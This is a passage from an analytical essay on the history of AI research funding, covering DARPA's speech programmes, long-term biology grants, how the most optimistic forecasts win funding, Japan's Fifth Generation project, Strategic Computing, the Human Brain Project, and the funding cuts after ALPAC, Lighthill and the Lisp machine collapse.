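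The programme also produced advances that its target did not measure. HEARSAY-II, a later Carnegie Mellon system, divided its knowledge among separate components that exchanged information through a shared database called a blackboard. AI researchers applied this design to other problems.

DRAGON, HARPY's predecessor, proved more important commercially. James and Janet Baker used statistical methods known as hidden Markov models to calculate which sequence of words was most likely to have produced the sounds, while most researchers were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar, the speaker and the subject of conversation. The Bakers' approach was very unusual for AI research at Carnegie Mellon, but it soon outperformed competing systems. Their company later built its dictation software on the same methods.

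DARPA did not plan for this approach to win. It paid several groups to try different methods, and one group included two graduate students with an unfashionable idea. It is hard to say how much the gap in large-scale DARPA funding until 1984 delayed progress, because IBM continued its own statistical research and computers were still too slow for practical dictation.

### What common tests gained and may have cost

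After DARPA returned to speech recognition through its Strategic Computing Program, it and the National Bureau of Standards held annual tests in which every group worked on the same tasks and speech material. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

Each group could see which methods had done best on one test and adopt them before the next. The National Research Council found that the best techniques spread rapidly among the participants and soon reached commercial products. Companies also gained a way to compare systems, and a laboratory could no longer impress a funder with a demonstration that suited only its own program.

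But the council adds that the tests may have reduced the variety of methods. A new approach often performs worse at first than one that others have refined for years. A group that tries a new approach may score poorly at the next evaluation and find it harder to renew its funding, so improving the current leader's method is safer. Critics connected this with a general decline in DARPA's interest in basic research.

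The Bakers' work complicates that criticism. Their method was unfashionable, but it gave good results early, so a common test in the 1970s would probably have helped them. The researchers at risk from annual tests are those whose methods take several years to work at all. A funder could protect them by setting aside some money for projects that do not have to take the tests until later.

The tests measured progress only on the tasks the organisers had chosen. By 1997 speech recognisers had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words and responded almost in real time, according to Lippmann (1997). Yet they had succeeded commercially in only a few narrow applications. Many researchers thought recognisers would not come into wide use until they came close to human performance in everyday listening conditions.

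### Evidence from biology on long-term funding

DARPA's history can't show the effect of its terms alone, because its budgets, managers and the available computers changed at the same time. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) offers a better comparison, between American biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit organisation, and those who depended mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research.

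| Term | Typical NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the backer selects | A project with defined results | A person, who can change projects |
| Time before renewal | Often three years | Usually five years |
| First review | As strict as later ones | Fairly lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Varies in quality and depth | Detailed advice from leading scientists |

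Azoulay and colleagues begin with the case of Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on it anyway, obtained good results within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize. He said his funding would have ended if the experiment had failed. A determined researcher can sometimes ignore a funder's preferences, as Capecchi did, but researchers who took the same risk and lost their grants are much less likely to become well known.

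The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The researchers chose prize winners rather than a random group of biologists because the investigators were already very successful. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators before appointment, then compared how much each group's output changed afterwards. After they removed people with no good match, 69 investigators and 348 prize winners remained.

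Appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by an estimated 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of papers in the field by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers whose citation ranking fell below that of their own lowest-ranked earlier paper. They changed subjects more often and used newer keywords. This pattern is consistent with their taking larger risks, since choosing better scientists would explain the extra successes but not so easily the extra failures.

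The two groups' output stayed close for about three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged the scheme after three years would have seen almost no benefit.

The institute still judged its scientists. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of the remainder lost theirs at the second. Recent output had little effect on the first decision but a strong effect on the second. The scheme therefore gave scientists freedom at first and a serious test later, which DARPA's early AI funding often lacked.

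The comparison does not firmly establish the effect of the terms themselves. Nobody assigned the scientists to the two groups at random, and the selectors may have recognised people who were about to try something new. The Howard Hughes scientists also had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the terms explain most of the difference, but acknowledge that their results may not apply to less accomplished scientists. Detailed feedback from eminent reviewers would also be hard to provide on a much larger scale.

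A biologist leading 10 to 25 people in one of these laboratories can abandon an experiment fairly quickly, while an AGI company that has bought years of computing power for one approach has less room to change. Citations measure influence on other researchers, whereas the backer of an AGI project wants to know whether a system works. The institute also chose people who had already done important independent research. The study therefore gives backers a reason to offer such people more time, but much less reason to give a long grant to a team that has only an ambitious design.

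### From universities to companies

Public money began moving towards industry well before companies dominated AI. About 60% of the Strategic Computing Program's funds went to industry. Including the programme's spending, applied research rose from 58% of federal AI spending in 1984 to 69% in 1988, according to figures the National Research Council cites. Spending on basic research nearly doubled over the same years, so the growth in applied research did not come from cuts to basic research.

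Today the balance is much more uneven, mainly because computing power is so expensive. In 2007, an average NIH grant of the kind in the biology study provided $225,000 a year in direct costs. The final training run for GPT-4.5, at an assumed $420 million, would have cost as much as about 1,900 years of such a grant. OpenAI's estimated research computing bill for 2024, at $5 billion, was about seven times what the Howard Hughes institute committed in a year at the time of the study. These comparisons ignore inflation and the different needs of the two fields, but neither would close so large a gap.

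Control of the machines is also concentrated in a few companies, above all Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. University researchers can rent much of this capacity, but they must choose questions that fit their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, tested algorithms on small models, and only a group with far more compute could check whether the results hold at the largest scales.

One argument that this narrows research is that it affects who chooses the questions. Azoulay and colleagues cite economists who see control over one's own research agenda as the main difference between academic and company research. A professor can spend ten years on an idea that colleagues dislike, provided the work is cheap enough. An employee needs the company's agreement, as does anyone who needs the company's computers to pursue an idea.

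The concern is greater because the leading laboratories rely heavily on similar language models. If Yann LeCun or Richard Sutton is right about the limits of these models, a better method might get a small university grant but never the funding for an experiment large enough to show its advantage.

Evidence also supports the argument that companies speed up research. IBM kept working on statistical speech recognition after DARPA had stopped its programme. Google researchers invented the Transformer, so companies can produce basic ideas as well as expensive products. Companies can also put large engineering teams on a promising result and test it on real users within months. Universities rarely have the staff or equipment to do this, and Licklider complained in 1975 about how slowly academic ideas reached working software.

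Companies do not always move faster, however. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was reluctant to turn simpler speech systems into products. Companies also do not have to give up variety in their research. LeCun's main objection to language models is technical, and a rich backer that agreed with it could pay for a large test of his alternative.

Which effect matters more depends on whether the present approach can lead to AGI. If it can, concentrating people and computers on it will probably save time; otherwise, the field will need ideas that someone kept working on elsewhere. In the 1970s DARPA could support several competing speech systems for $3 million a year, and the computers of the day were enough to show the value of one unfashionable method. Supporting alternatives will cost far more if a new approach to general intelligence shows its strengths only after a very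 large training run.

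## How promises win funding, and what national programmes delivered

Projects usually win funding by forecasting what they will achieve. Some applicants exaggerate to beat their rivals, but the winning forecast tends to be too optimistic even when every applicant is honest.

### Why the shortest estimate wins

Suppose ten teams ask a backer to fund AGI projects, and each would really need 30 years. None of them knows this, so each gives its honest estimate. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 years, which means that about two thirds of such estimates fall between 20 and 40 years. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the lowest of ten estimates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true figure:

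30 − (1.54 × 10) = 14.6 years

A backer who chooses the fastest plan will therefore expect AGI in about 15 years from a team that needs 30. Each team has only a 7% chance of estimating less than 15 years, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 50%. The more teams compete, the more the winning estimate understates the time needed.

| Competing teams | Average of the shortest estimate | True time needed |
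|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 24.4 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 18.4 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 14.6 years | 30 years |
| 50 | 7.5 years | 30 years |

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil field is often the company that most overestimated how much oil is there.

The error is larger when the work is harder to predict. If estimates for a more familiar job had a standard deviation of 3 years, the shortest of ten would average 25.4 years. Honest estimates for AGI probably vary much more, so competition distorts the winning estimate more.

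If a backer saw all ten estimates and averaged them, the result would be within roughly three years of the truth about two thirds of the time. But many backers never see the long estimates. If a backer won't consider estimates over 20 years, only one or two of the ten teams can apply, and their estimates will again average about 15 years. Averaging also fails if every team has overlooked the same obstacle.

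Choosing the shortest estimate can still be sensible if some teams are faster than others. Suppose the time each team actually needs also varies, with an average of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10. The shortest of the ten estimates will then average about 8 years, and the team that gave it will need about 19 on average. The backer gets a team much faster than average but still waits more than twice as long as promised. A missed date is therefore weak evidence that the team lied or that the backer chose badly.

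### How promises become obligations

The calculation covers only the moment of choice, while the sociology of expectations studies what promises do before and after it. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field as studying how expectations in science and technology are informally produced and circulated. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a technology has proved useful, when its supporters still have to sustain investment in it. AGI projects have been in that position for most of their history.

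Researchers can win allies with a promise because it gives people outside the laboratory a reason to care about the research. An official can present it as an answer to a national problem, and a company can see a future product in it. Harro van Lente, who contributed to Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), has described a promise-requirement cycle, in which researchers make a promise, others accept it and put it on their agenda, and the researchers then have to meet it. In return, the researchers get money and some protection while they try.

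By then the promise is hard to withdraw. The official has defended the budget in public, companies have lent staff, and young researchers have built careers on the chosen method. If the work goes badly, all of them lose less by redefining the goal than by abandoning it.

The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002 to study these dynamics, observes that early hype often far exceeds the eventual results. However, some promises help bring about the results they predict. Chip makers planned their investments around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and those investments helped keep the doubling going. A large promise therefore does not mean that a project will fail, but it gives a backer little information about whether the method works.

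### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1955) gave artificial intelligence its name and made a more careful promise than many later ones. McCarthy and his three co-authors asked for a two-month study in which ten men would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on it for a summer.

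This was a conditional forecast of progress, not a promise to build a thinking machine by September. It was nearly impossible to prove wrong because nobody defined "a significant advance". The organisers estimated the cost at $13,500, according to the website AIWS, and the Rockefeller Foundation provided $7,500, a little over half.

The Dartmouth proposal set out an untested idea, and its signatories' reputations and employers helped it as much as its contents did. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories was already famous for information theory, and the National Research Council concluded that John McCarthy would not have got the Rockefeller Foundation's attention without him. Nathaniel Rochester brought IBM's support, and both companies paid for their own researchers to attend.

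The best result reported at Dartmouth was the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described it there, had developed it with the programmer J.C. Shaw, almost entirely with Air Force money and not with the grant. The workshop contributed by bringing together people who went on to lead the field.

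After their first successes, researchers at Carnegie and MIT began offering bold visions of what computers might achieve, and these became exaggerated as they reached the public. National governments later paid far more than the Rockefeller Foundation had, in return for much more specific promises.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning a computer that would differ fundamentally from existing machines. The planning committee set out its proposal in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). It said the machines' intelligence would improve until it came to "approach that of a human being", and it planned to complete prototypes by 1990.

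The report set numerical targets for many parts of this goal:

- A translation system would handle 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to human translators, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation.
- A phonetic typewriter would recognise about 10,000 spoken words and correct its own errors.
- A program would play the board game Go at the level of a first-grade amateur.
- A knowledge base would store 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data.
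- An inference machine would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, when existing machines managed 10,000 to 100,000.

The committee expected these systems to ease Japan's main worries of the time by saving energy, helping an ageing society, raising productivity in farming and services, and giving the country bargaining power abroad. Its members came from universities, a bank, the national telephone company and most of Japan's large computer manufacturers. The plan thus promised to help with problems that concerned several ministries, and companies that might otherwise have opposed it had helped to write it.

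The technical idea was much narrower. A conventional program lists the steps a computer should take, in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them. For example, it can find all the grandparents from a list of parents and the rule "every parent of a parent is a grandparent". Many of these inferences do not depend on each other, so a machine with many processors could make them at the same time. The planners hoped that one logical language could connect parallel machines to programs that used human knowledge.

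*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre, ICOT. According to Furukawa, the project aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors in ten years, spending three on basic techniques, four on subsystems and three on the complete machine. MITI later added an eleventh year.

The ministry paid about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second, 21 billion for the next three years and 3.6 billion for 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

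Support grew well before the machines were ready. Creative Computing (1984) reported that many companies, including some that lent the project researchers, had at first thought it too idealistic. Two years later they had changed their minds, but they still contributed staff rather than money. By then the government's annual contribution had risen from 470 million yen to 5.1 billion.

The research soon ran into difficulty because Prolog, the logic language the project had adopted, had no built-in way to run several processes at once. Kazunori Ueda designed a language, GHC, which did have one, and the team based its main programming language, KL1, on it. Furukawa considered GHC the most important achievement for the project's success. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on an interim machine with 64 processors. One critic contrasted this with the thousand originally announced, but the project's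 director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, called progress very satisfactory.

By 1992 the project had built parallel inference machines and an operating system for them, PIMOS, written in KL1. The machines reached 100 million inferences per second, the lower end of the planners' target range. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* claimed that the machines and PIMOS together formed the fastest symbol-processing machine. That speed could not bring it close to human intelligence, because a machine can only draw conclusions from the facts and rules it has. If its rules about language are poor, for example, it will translate badly at any speed.

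### How the project was judged

The project's most favourable reviews came from a meeting whose setup encouraged them. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) shows that Fuchi chaired it himself. The meeting was closed to the public, and each of the ten overseas scientists on the programme had ten minutes to speak. The guide described the overseas guests as researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it.

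One of the speakers, Shapiro (1992), wrote that the workshop resembled "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. Speaker after speaker from what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the ministry to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro shared their admiration, and added that the opinions might have been similar because they were sensible.

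Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project "an outstanding success" and said it had met its core milestones. He acknowledged that his long sympathy with it might have biased him. He also refused to check the project's results against the 1981 report item by item, because he thought this meaningless for basic research. He said the report had included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets.

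This explanation is only partly convincing. The 1981 report included a general vision, but it also listed vocabularies, accuracy rates and a playing standard for Go under the heading of targets. If those figures were there to win political support, it is hard to blame the public for believing them. Bibel's account also shows how a promise can be reinterpreted after the money has been spent.

Even the project's admirers saw few practical results. Bibel put its economic impact in 1992 at probably close to zero, though he expected much more later. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, praised the science but was disappointed that so few real applications had appeared, even among the Japanese manufacturers that had supplied the researchers. Shapiro concluded that the project had shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was superior. He thought the people who needed the applications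 should have developed them, rather than ICOT's staff in an artificial setting.

The reviewers gave several reasons for this. The software ran only on ICOT's special machines, so other groups could not easily use it. The hardware and basic software took so long that the team had little time left for applications. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, also thought the schedule was too rigid, because nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* reports, however, that ICOT planned each stage in detail only after the previous one. Even so, the project kept the same general approach and commitment to building its own hardware.

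A 1992 New York Times story, reproduced by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, gave the least favourable verdict. It reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the computer industry had gone in another direction. According to the story, the project's path had looked wise in 1982 but no longer did, and Japan's willingness to stay with a long-term plan had become a weakness. Fuchi said that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

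Lack of money is not the main cause of the result in any of these accounts. MITI paid for a full extra year and then for a two-year follow-on project, which adapted the software to ordinary Unix computers. The reviewers did ask for continued funding, but to preserve and spread what the project had already made.

### How fear of Japan released money elsewhere

The Fifth Generation project may have had its quickest effects outside Japan. Its announcement persuaded many Americans that the Japanese were about to overtake the US computer industry. In 1984 Creative Computing told its American readers that the new computers would learn, draw inferences and make decisions, which only people had done before.

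American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which later became Cyc's first home. The New York Times reported that the Defense Department began a large programme partly to meet the Japanese challenge. According to Warren, the perceived threat also stimulated Britain's Alvey programme, and Bibel says the same of ESPRIT, the European research programme. Warren distinguishes programmes prompted by this threat from some newer institutes, such as SICS in Sweden, which came more from shared scientific interests.

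DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, only a year after ICOT opened, when there were hardly any Japanese results for foreign governments to respond to. A rival's plan is useful to researchers seeking funds because they need only persuade the government that it might succeed. Officials cannot easily test the plan, and ignoring it could be very damaging if it does succeed.

Such fear can make money available for research that deserved it anyway, but it can also spread one group's optimistic estimate to several countries. In the example of the ten teams, the shortest estimate misled only the backer who accepted it. If other governments expect a rival to have AGI by that date, they may base their own deadlines on it. The mistaken estimate then no longer looks like an outlier, because they are all using it.

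### The Strategic Computing Program

DARPA built its ten-year, $1 billion programme around one application for each branch of the armed forces. The Air Force would get a pilot's associate, the Army a self-driving land vehicle, and the Navy a system for managing air battles. DARPA meant these applications to interest the services in AI and give the basic research a direction.

The plan required scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. The National Research Council contrasts it with the Apollo programme, which was mainly an engineering project based on established science. A self-driving vehicle needed computer vision that could cope with shadows and uneven ground, and in 1983 no one knew how to do this reliably. The estimate for such a project has a very wide spread, and the first calculation predicts that over-optimism is greatest when the spread is wide.

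The programme increased federal spending on AI, although its direct effect was smaller than the totals suggest.

| Federal AI research funding | 1984 | 1988 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Program | $49 million | $115 million | $66 million |
| All other federal funding | $57 million | $159 million | $102 million |
| Total | $106 million | $274 million | $168 million |

About 60% of the increase therefore came from outside the programme. The programme might have encouraged some of that spending by making AI seem more important, but one cannot tell from the figures whether it did. The council also warns that budget categories for programmes of this kind are somewhat arbitrary.

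From 1984 to 1988, the programme accounted for about $435 million of AI research. More than 20 of its 30 prime contractors in software and AI were established defence companies. Their trouble meeting the milestones helped shift attention in high-performance computing from AI to problems such as weather prediction and scientific visualisation. The market for specialised Lisp computers, which the programme had helped create, collapsed.

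In *Strategic Computing*, their 2002 history of the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at about $1 billion, so DARPA kept roughly to its original sum. They credit the programme with significant technical successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. The shared goal gave many separate projects a direction but did not solve the problem of coordinating them.

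That problem followed from the programme's design. DARPA wanted to develop new chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time and then combine them in the three applications. If a vision program needed a faster computer that was two years late, its developers had to wait or write for an older machine. The difficulty of fitting the parts together was an early sign that the plan was too ambitious, and more money for each part could not have removed it.

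Strategic Computing had more success with speech recognition than with its military systems, perhaps partly because the speech work was more mature. Speech researchers could build on the Bakers' statistical methods, while the designers of the military systems had to combine several techniques that were not yet reliable on their own.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe's Human Brain Project raised money by promising to simulate the brain, a bold forecast about a scientific unknown very similar to that of AGI. A brain simulation tries to reproduce what neurons do, but it could copy many of their electrical signals without being able to hold a conversation or learn a job. An AGI also need not work like a brain at all.

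Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told the TED conference in Oxford in 2009 that it was possible to build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. He had been simulating small pieces of rodent brain since 2005. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and neuroscientists lacked a complete map of their connections and a full account of how those connections change.

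In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, led by Markram, as one of two flagship research programmes. The announced budget was about €1 billion over ten years, part of which was to come from national governments and the participating institutions. The project also promised better treatments for brain disease and new kinds of computer, so it had something to offer doctors and industry as well as neuroscientists.

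The dispute over the project's goals became public within a year of the project's start. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and several hundred others later signed it. They objected to the project's narrow emphasis on simulation, especially after its leaders dropped much of the work on cognition from its core plans. They also criticised how it was run, called for an independent review and threatened to boycott its funding.

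A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, largely agreed with the critics. In its 2015 report, the committee called for new management and the return of cognitive neuroscience. It also found that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations and damaged the project's scientific credibility. Markram's three-man executive committee was dissolved, and the project turned increasingly towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. Katrin Amunts, a specialist in brain mapping, later became its scientific director.

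The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. According to a Nature news feature that summer, it had produced thousands of papers and detailed maps of some 200 brain regions but had not simulated a whole human brain. One member described its output as fragmented. Its most lasting product is probably EBRAINS, a collection of data and software that researchers can use for many purposes, including some unrelated to Markram's original plan.

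If the Commission had funded a data service from the start, it could have judged the project by how many researchers used it. Instead, a useful service looked like a retreat from the original promise. It is hard to say whether the Commission would have given such a service close to €600 million.

### Comparing the three programmes

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Human Brain Project |
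|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Computers approaching human intelligence, with prototypes by 1990 | Machine intelligence in three military systems | A simulated human brain in about ten years |
| Money | About 54 billion yen | About $1 billion | About €600 million |
| Result | Fast parallel logic machines that few people used | Better component technologies, but missed milestones | Atlases, data and software, but no whole-brain simulation |
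| Explanation afterwards | The public misread the goals, the industry changed, and applications had too little time | The techniques fell short or did not fit together | The project was too narrow, poorly governed and oversold |

All three programmes changed their emphasis after winning funding. Japan's project came to be judged by the speed and elegance of its logic machines, American managers moved towards high-performance computing, and the Human Brain Project became largely a provider of research tools. This fits van Lente's account, in which people find it easier to redefine a promise than to withdraw it. But some of these changes were good management, since a programme that ignored its early results would have wasted more.

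Later explanations of the programmes' results mostly concern methods, management and timing. Only the Human Brain Project spent much less than its headline budget, and even there the main dispute was about what to fund. The programmes' histories do not support the argument that ten times as much money would have solved the technical problems, because the extra money would have funded more of an approach that still had a central scientific gap.

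We cannot estimate from three famous programmes how often large promises fail, because people study these programmes partly for their bold promises and public disappointments. Historians are less likely to study a programme that met a modest goal on time.

### Were the by-products worth the cost?

Defenders of these programmes argue that they should not be judged only by their promises, and point above all to the people the programmes trained. ICOT employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa, but companies regularly replaced the staff they had lent. Bibel so counts hundreds of researchers who learned from the project, and the New York Times thought the number might reach thousands. Warren believed these researchers took research experience back to their companies after about three years, and Gallaire expected Japanese manufacturers to draw on that experience when they needed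 designers of parallel computers.

The project spent about $830,000 per person trained if it trained 500 people, or about $210,000 if it trained 2,000. That would be a high price for training alone, but the money also paid for machines, software and hundreds of papers. The project also brought Japanese computer scientists into much closer contact with foreign colleagues, which both Bibel and Warren considered a major benefit.

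Bibel proposed a good test for such claims, which is to compare the world with the project to the world without it. He credited the Fifth Generation project with provoking MCC, ESPRIT and other foreign programmes. But the comparison should also include the costs of those programmes, since the governments might otherwise have spent the money on other computer research. The engineers might also have learned as much from smaller projects with a more realistic goal.

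The US National Research Council described the returns on federal AI research as enormous, citing new research centres, many new doctorates and techniques that companies later built into ordinary software. But its assessment covers several decades of funding, including DARPA's much less restrictive early grants, so it does not show that the Strategic Computing programme earned back its $1 billion.

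Useful by-products also need further support. Several reviewers warned MITI that ICOT's software would disappear if no one maintained it. To get people to use it, Shapiro proposed that ICOT offer research groups around the world about 50 grants of 10 million yen a year each. The grants would cost 500 million yen a year in total, about 14% of the project's 1992 budget. He thought this would bring a much higher return than paying a team inside ICOT to develop applications.

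The best argument for the large programmes is that a modest proposal might have received no funding. Japanese companies became enthusiastic about the Fifth Generation project before it had produced much, and a plan to train engineers and improve logic programming probably would not have excited them as much. If so, the by-products depended partly on the exaggerated promise. A backer can knowingly accept such a promise if it first asks whether the trained people and partial results would be worth the money if the main goal failed.

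## What happens to research when funding falls

The national programmes changed direction while they still had money. Other research has lost its funding altogether, either because a backer judged the results poor or because backers had less to spend. If a funder drops one subject while its total budget holds steady, it has probably lost confidence in that subject. A general shortage of money is more likely if unrelated work loses funding at the same time.

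### How a cut spreads

Funders rarely cancel a running grant, so a cut usually begins with refused renewals. Suppose a laboratory has six three-year grants, two of which end each year, and its funder starts renewing only one of the two. The laboratory will lose one grant a year and have three left after three years. If it also admits two doctoral students a year instead of four, and a doctorate takes five years, it will still produce four graduates a year for the next five years. The number of new doctorates can therefore hold steady for years after funding starts to fall, and stay low for years after it recovers.

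Professors with permanent posts usually stay, while researchers on short contracts have to leave. Those who remain can apply to another funder, take their idea to a company or give the same work a different name. Renaming makes the decline hard to measure, because the number of projects labelled AI falls faster than the amount of AI research.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

US agencies began paying for machine translation in the 1950s, largely to read Soviet science. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into clear English. Ten years later the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on what to support next, so the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee under John Pierce. Pierce later opposed DARPA's speech programme.

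*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the ALPAC committee, found that no machine had usefully translated general scientific text without human help, and the committee expected none to do so soon. The report printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One system gave several English words wherever it could not select a single translation, and another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". All four translations read worse than those from the 1954 demonstration, which had used much simpler sentences.

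The committee also compared the machines with human translators. People who read unedited machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing improved the text but removed the saving, since the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

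Some of the cuts to machine translation funding came before the ALPAC report, according to the committee's own accounts, although most histories treat the report as the trigger. The Air Force, the largest backer, spent just over $2 million on machine translation in fiscal 1964 and $680,000 in fiscal 1965, which ended before the committee submitted its report in August 1965. The last CIA grant listed for Georgetown ran only to March 1963. Nelson (1967) likewise said in Science that the agencies had grown more pessimistic and reduced their spending over the previous four or five years. The report made those decisions much harder to reverse, and American funding for machine translation soon dried up.

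Hutchins (1996) notes that people often forget or misunderstand what the report said. It recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science in its own right. Other scientists feared that the report, read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation, so in July 1966 Pierce proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. This was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation and related work, which was about $19.8 million over roughly a decade, or about $2 million a year.

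This was mainly a judgement on results, and a reasonable one given the evidence in 1966. But the committee measured demand by the needs of the US government, which mostly wanted Russian science in English. Canada had to publish official information in both English and French, and in 1977 its weather service began using METEO, a system from the University of Montreal that translated forecasts. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so they suited the methods of the time. The US Air Force also kept using machine translation, and replaced its old system with SYSTRAN in 1970.

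### The Lighthill report

A few years later Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics, to review AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then offered a lay person's view in his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*.

Lighthill divided the subject into three parts. He supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed ambitious work, including much robotics, that tried to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. His main technical objection was that methods that worked on small problems failed as the possibilities multiplied. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. At the time, other researchers were proving that many central AI problems were hard in this way.

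The council published the survey together with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, argued that basic research on intelligence deserved support. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main value lay in theories of human thought, which he called cognitive science, and Donald Michie defended the robot research at Edinburgh. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was more sympathetic to Lighthill and disliked the label "artificial intelligence".

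John McCarthy replied from Stanford in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, pointing out that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. McCarthy's main objection was that some problems, such as how any system can find a way to reach a goal, belonged to AI itself and not to industrial automation or the study of brains. Lighthill's division therefore excluded the subject McCarthy thought he was working on.

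The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, the most important in Britain. McCarthy describes the report's purpose more neutrally, as helping the council decide on grant applications. If Haigh is right, the council decided against funding Edinburgh's robots before the review that people usually blame for that decision.

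According to Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, British AI research did not recover from the council's funding cuts for about ten years, until the Alvey programme brought new money in 1983. Yet Edinburgh remained productive. David Warren and his colleagues developed an efficient version of Prolog, which Japan's Fifth Generation project later adopted, and Geoffrey Hinton completed his doctorate there in 1978.

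The report's effect in the United States is less certain. DARPA's move away from robotics followed the report, but the National Research Council also quotes Saul Amarel, a leading American researcher, who said the report "didn't affect this country". DARPA was also under pressure from the Mansfield Amendment, so it might have asked for more practical work even without the British report.

### The collapse of Lisp machines and expert systems

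In the 1980s companies and investors put far more money into AI. Many researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language suited to handling symbols and lists, but ordinary computers ran it slowly. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. A well-equipped machine could cost more than $100,000.

Other start-ups sold software for building expert systems. The usual example of a successful expert system was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon designed to help Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) configure computers for its customers. It began with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. One founder recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week.

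At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military and Japanese programmes failed, every start-up closed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter". Haigh recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) and concludes that much of the scenario had come true by the end of the 1980s.

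Cheaper workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, undermined the Lisp machines. Sun could spread its costs over many kinds of customer and use general-purpose chips, which improved quickly. A small company could not easily match the investment behind those chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a Lisp machine starts out five times as fast as an ordinary workstation at running Lisp, but gets 20% faster each year while the workstation gets 60% faster. The workstation catches up in less than six years, and buyers may switch sooner if the workstation costs much less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics in 1993.

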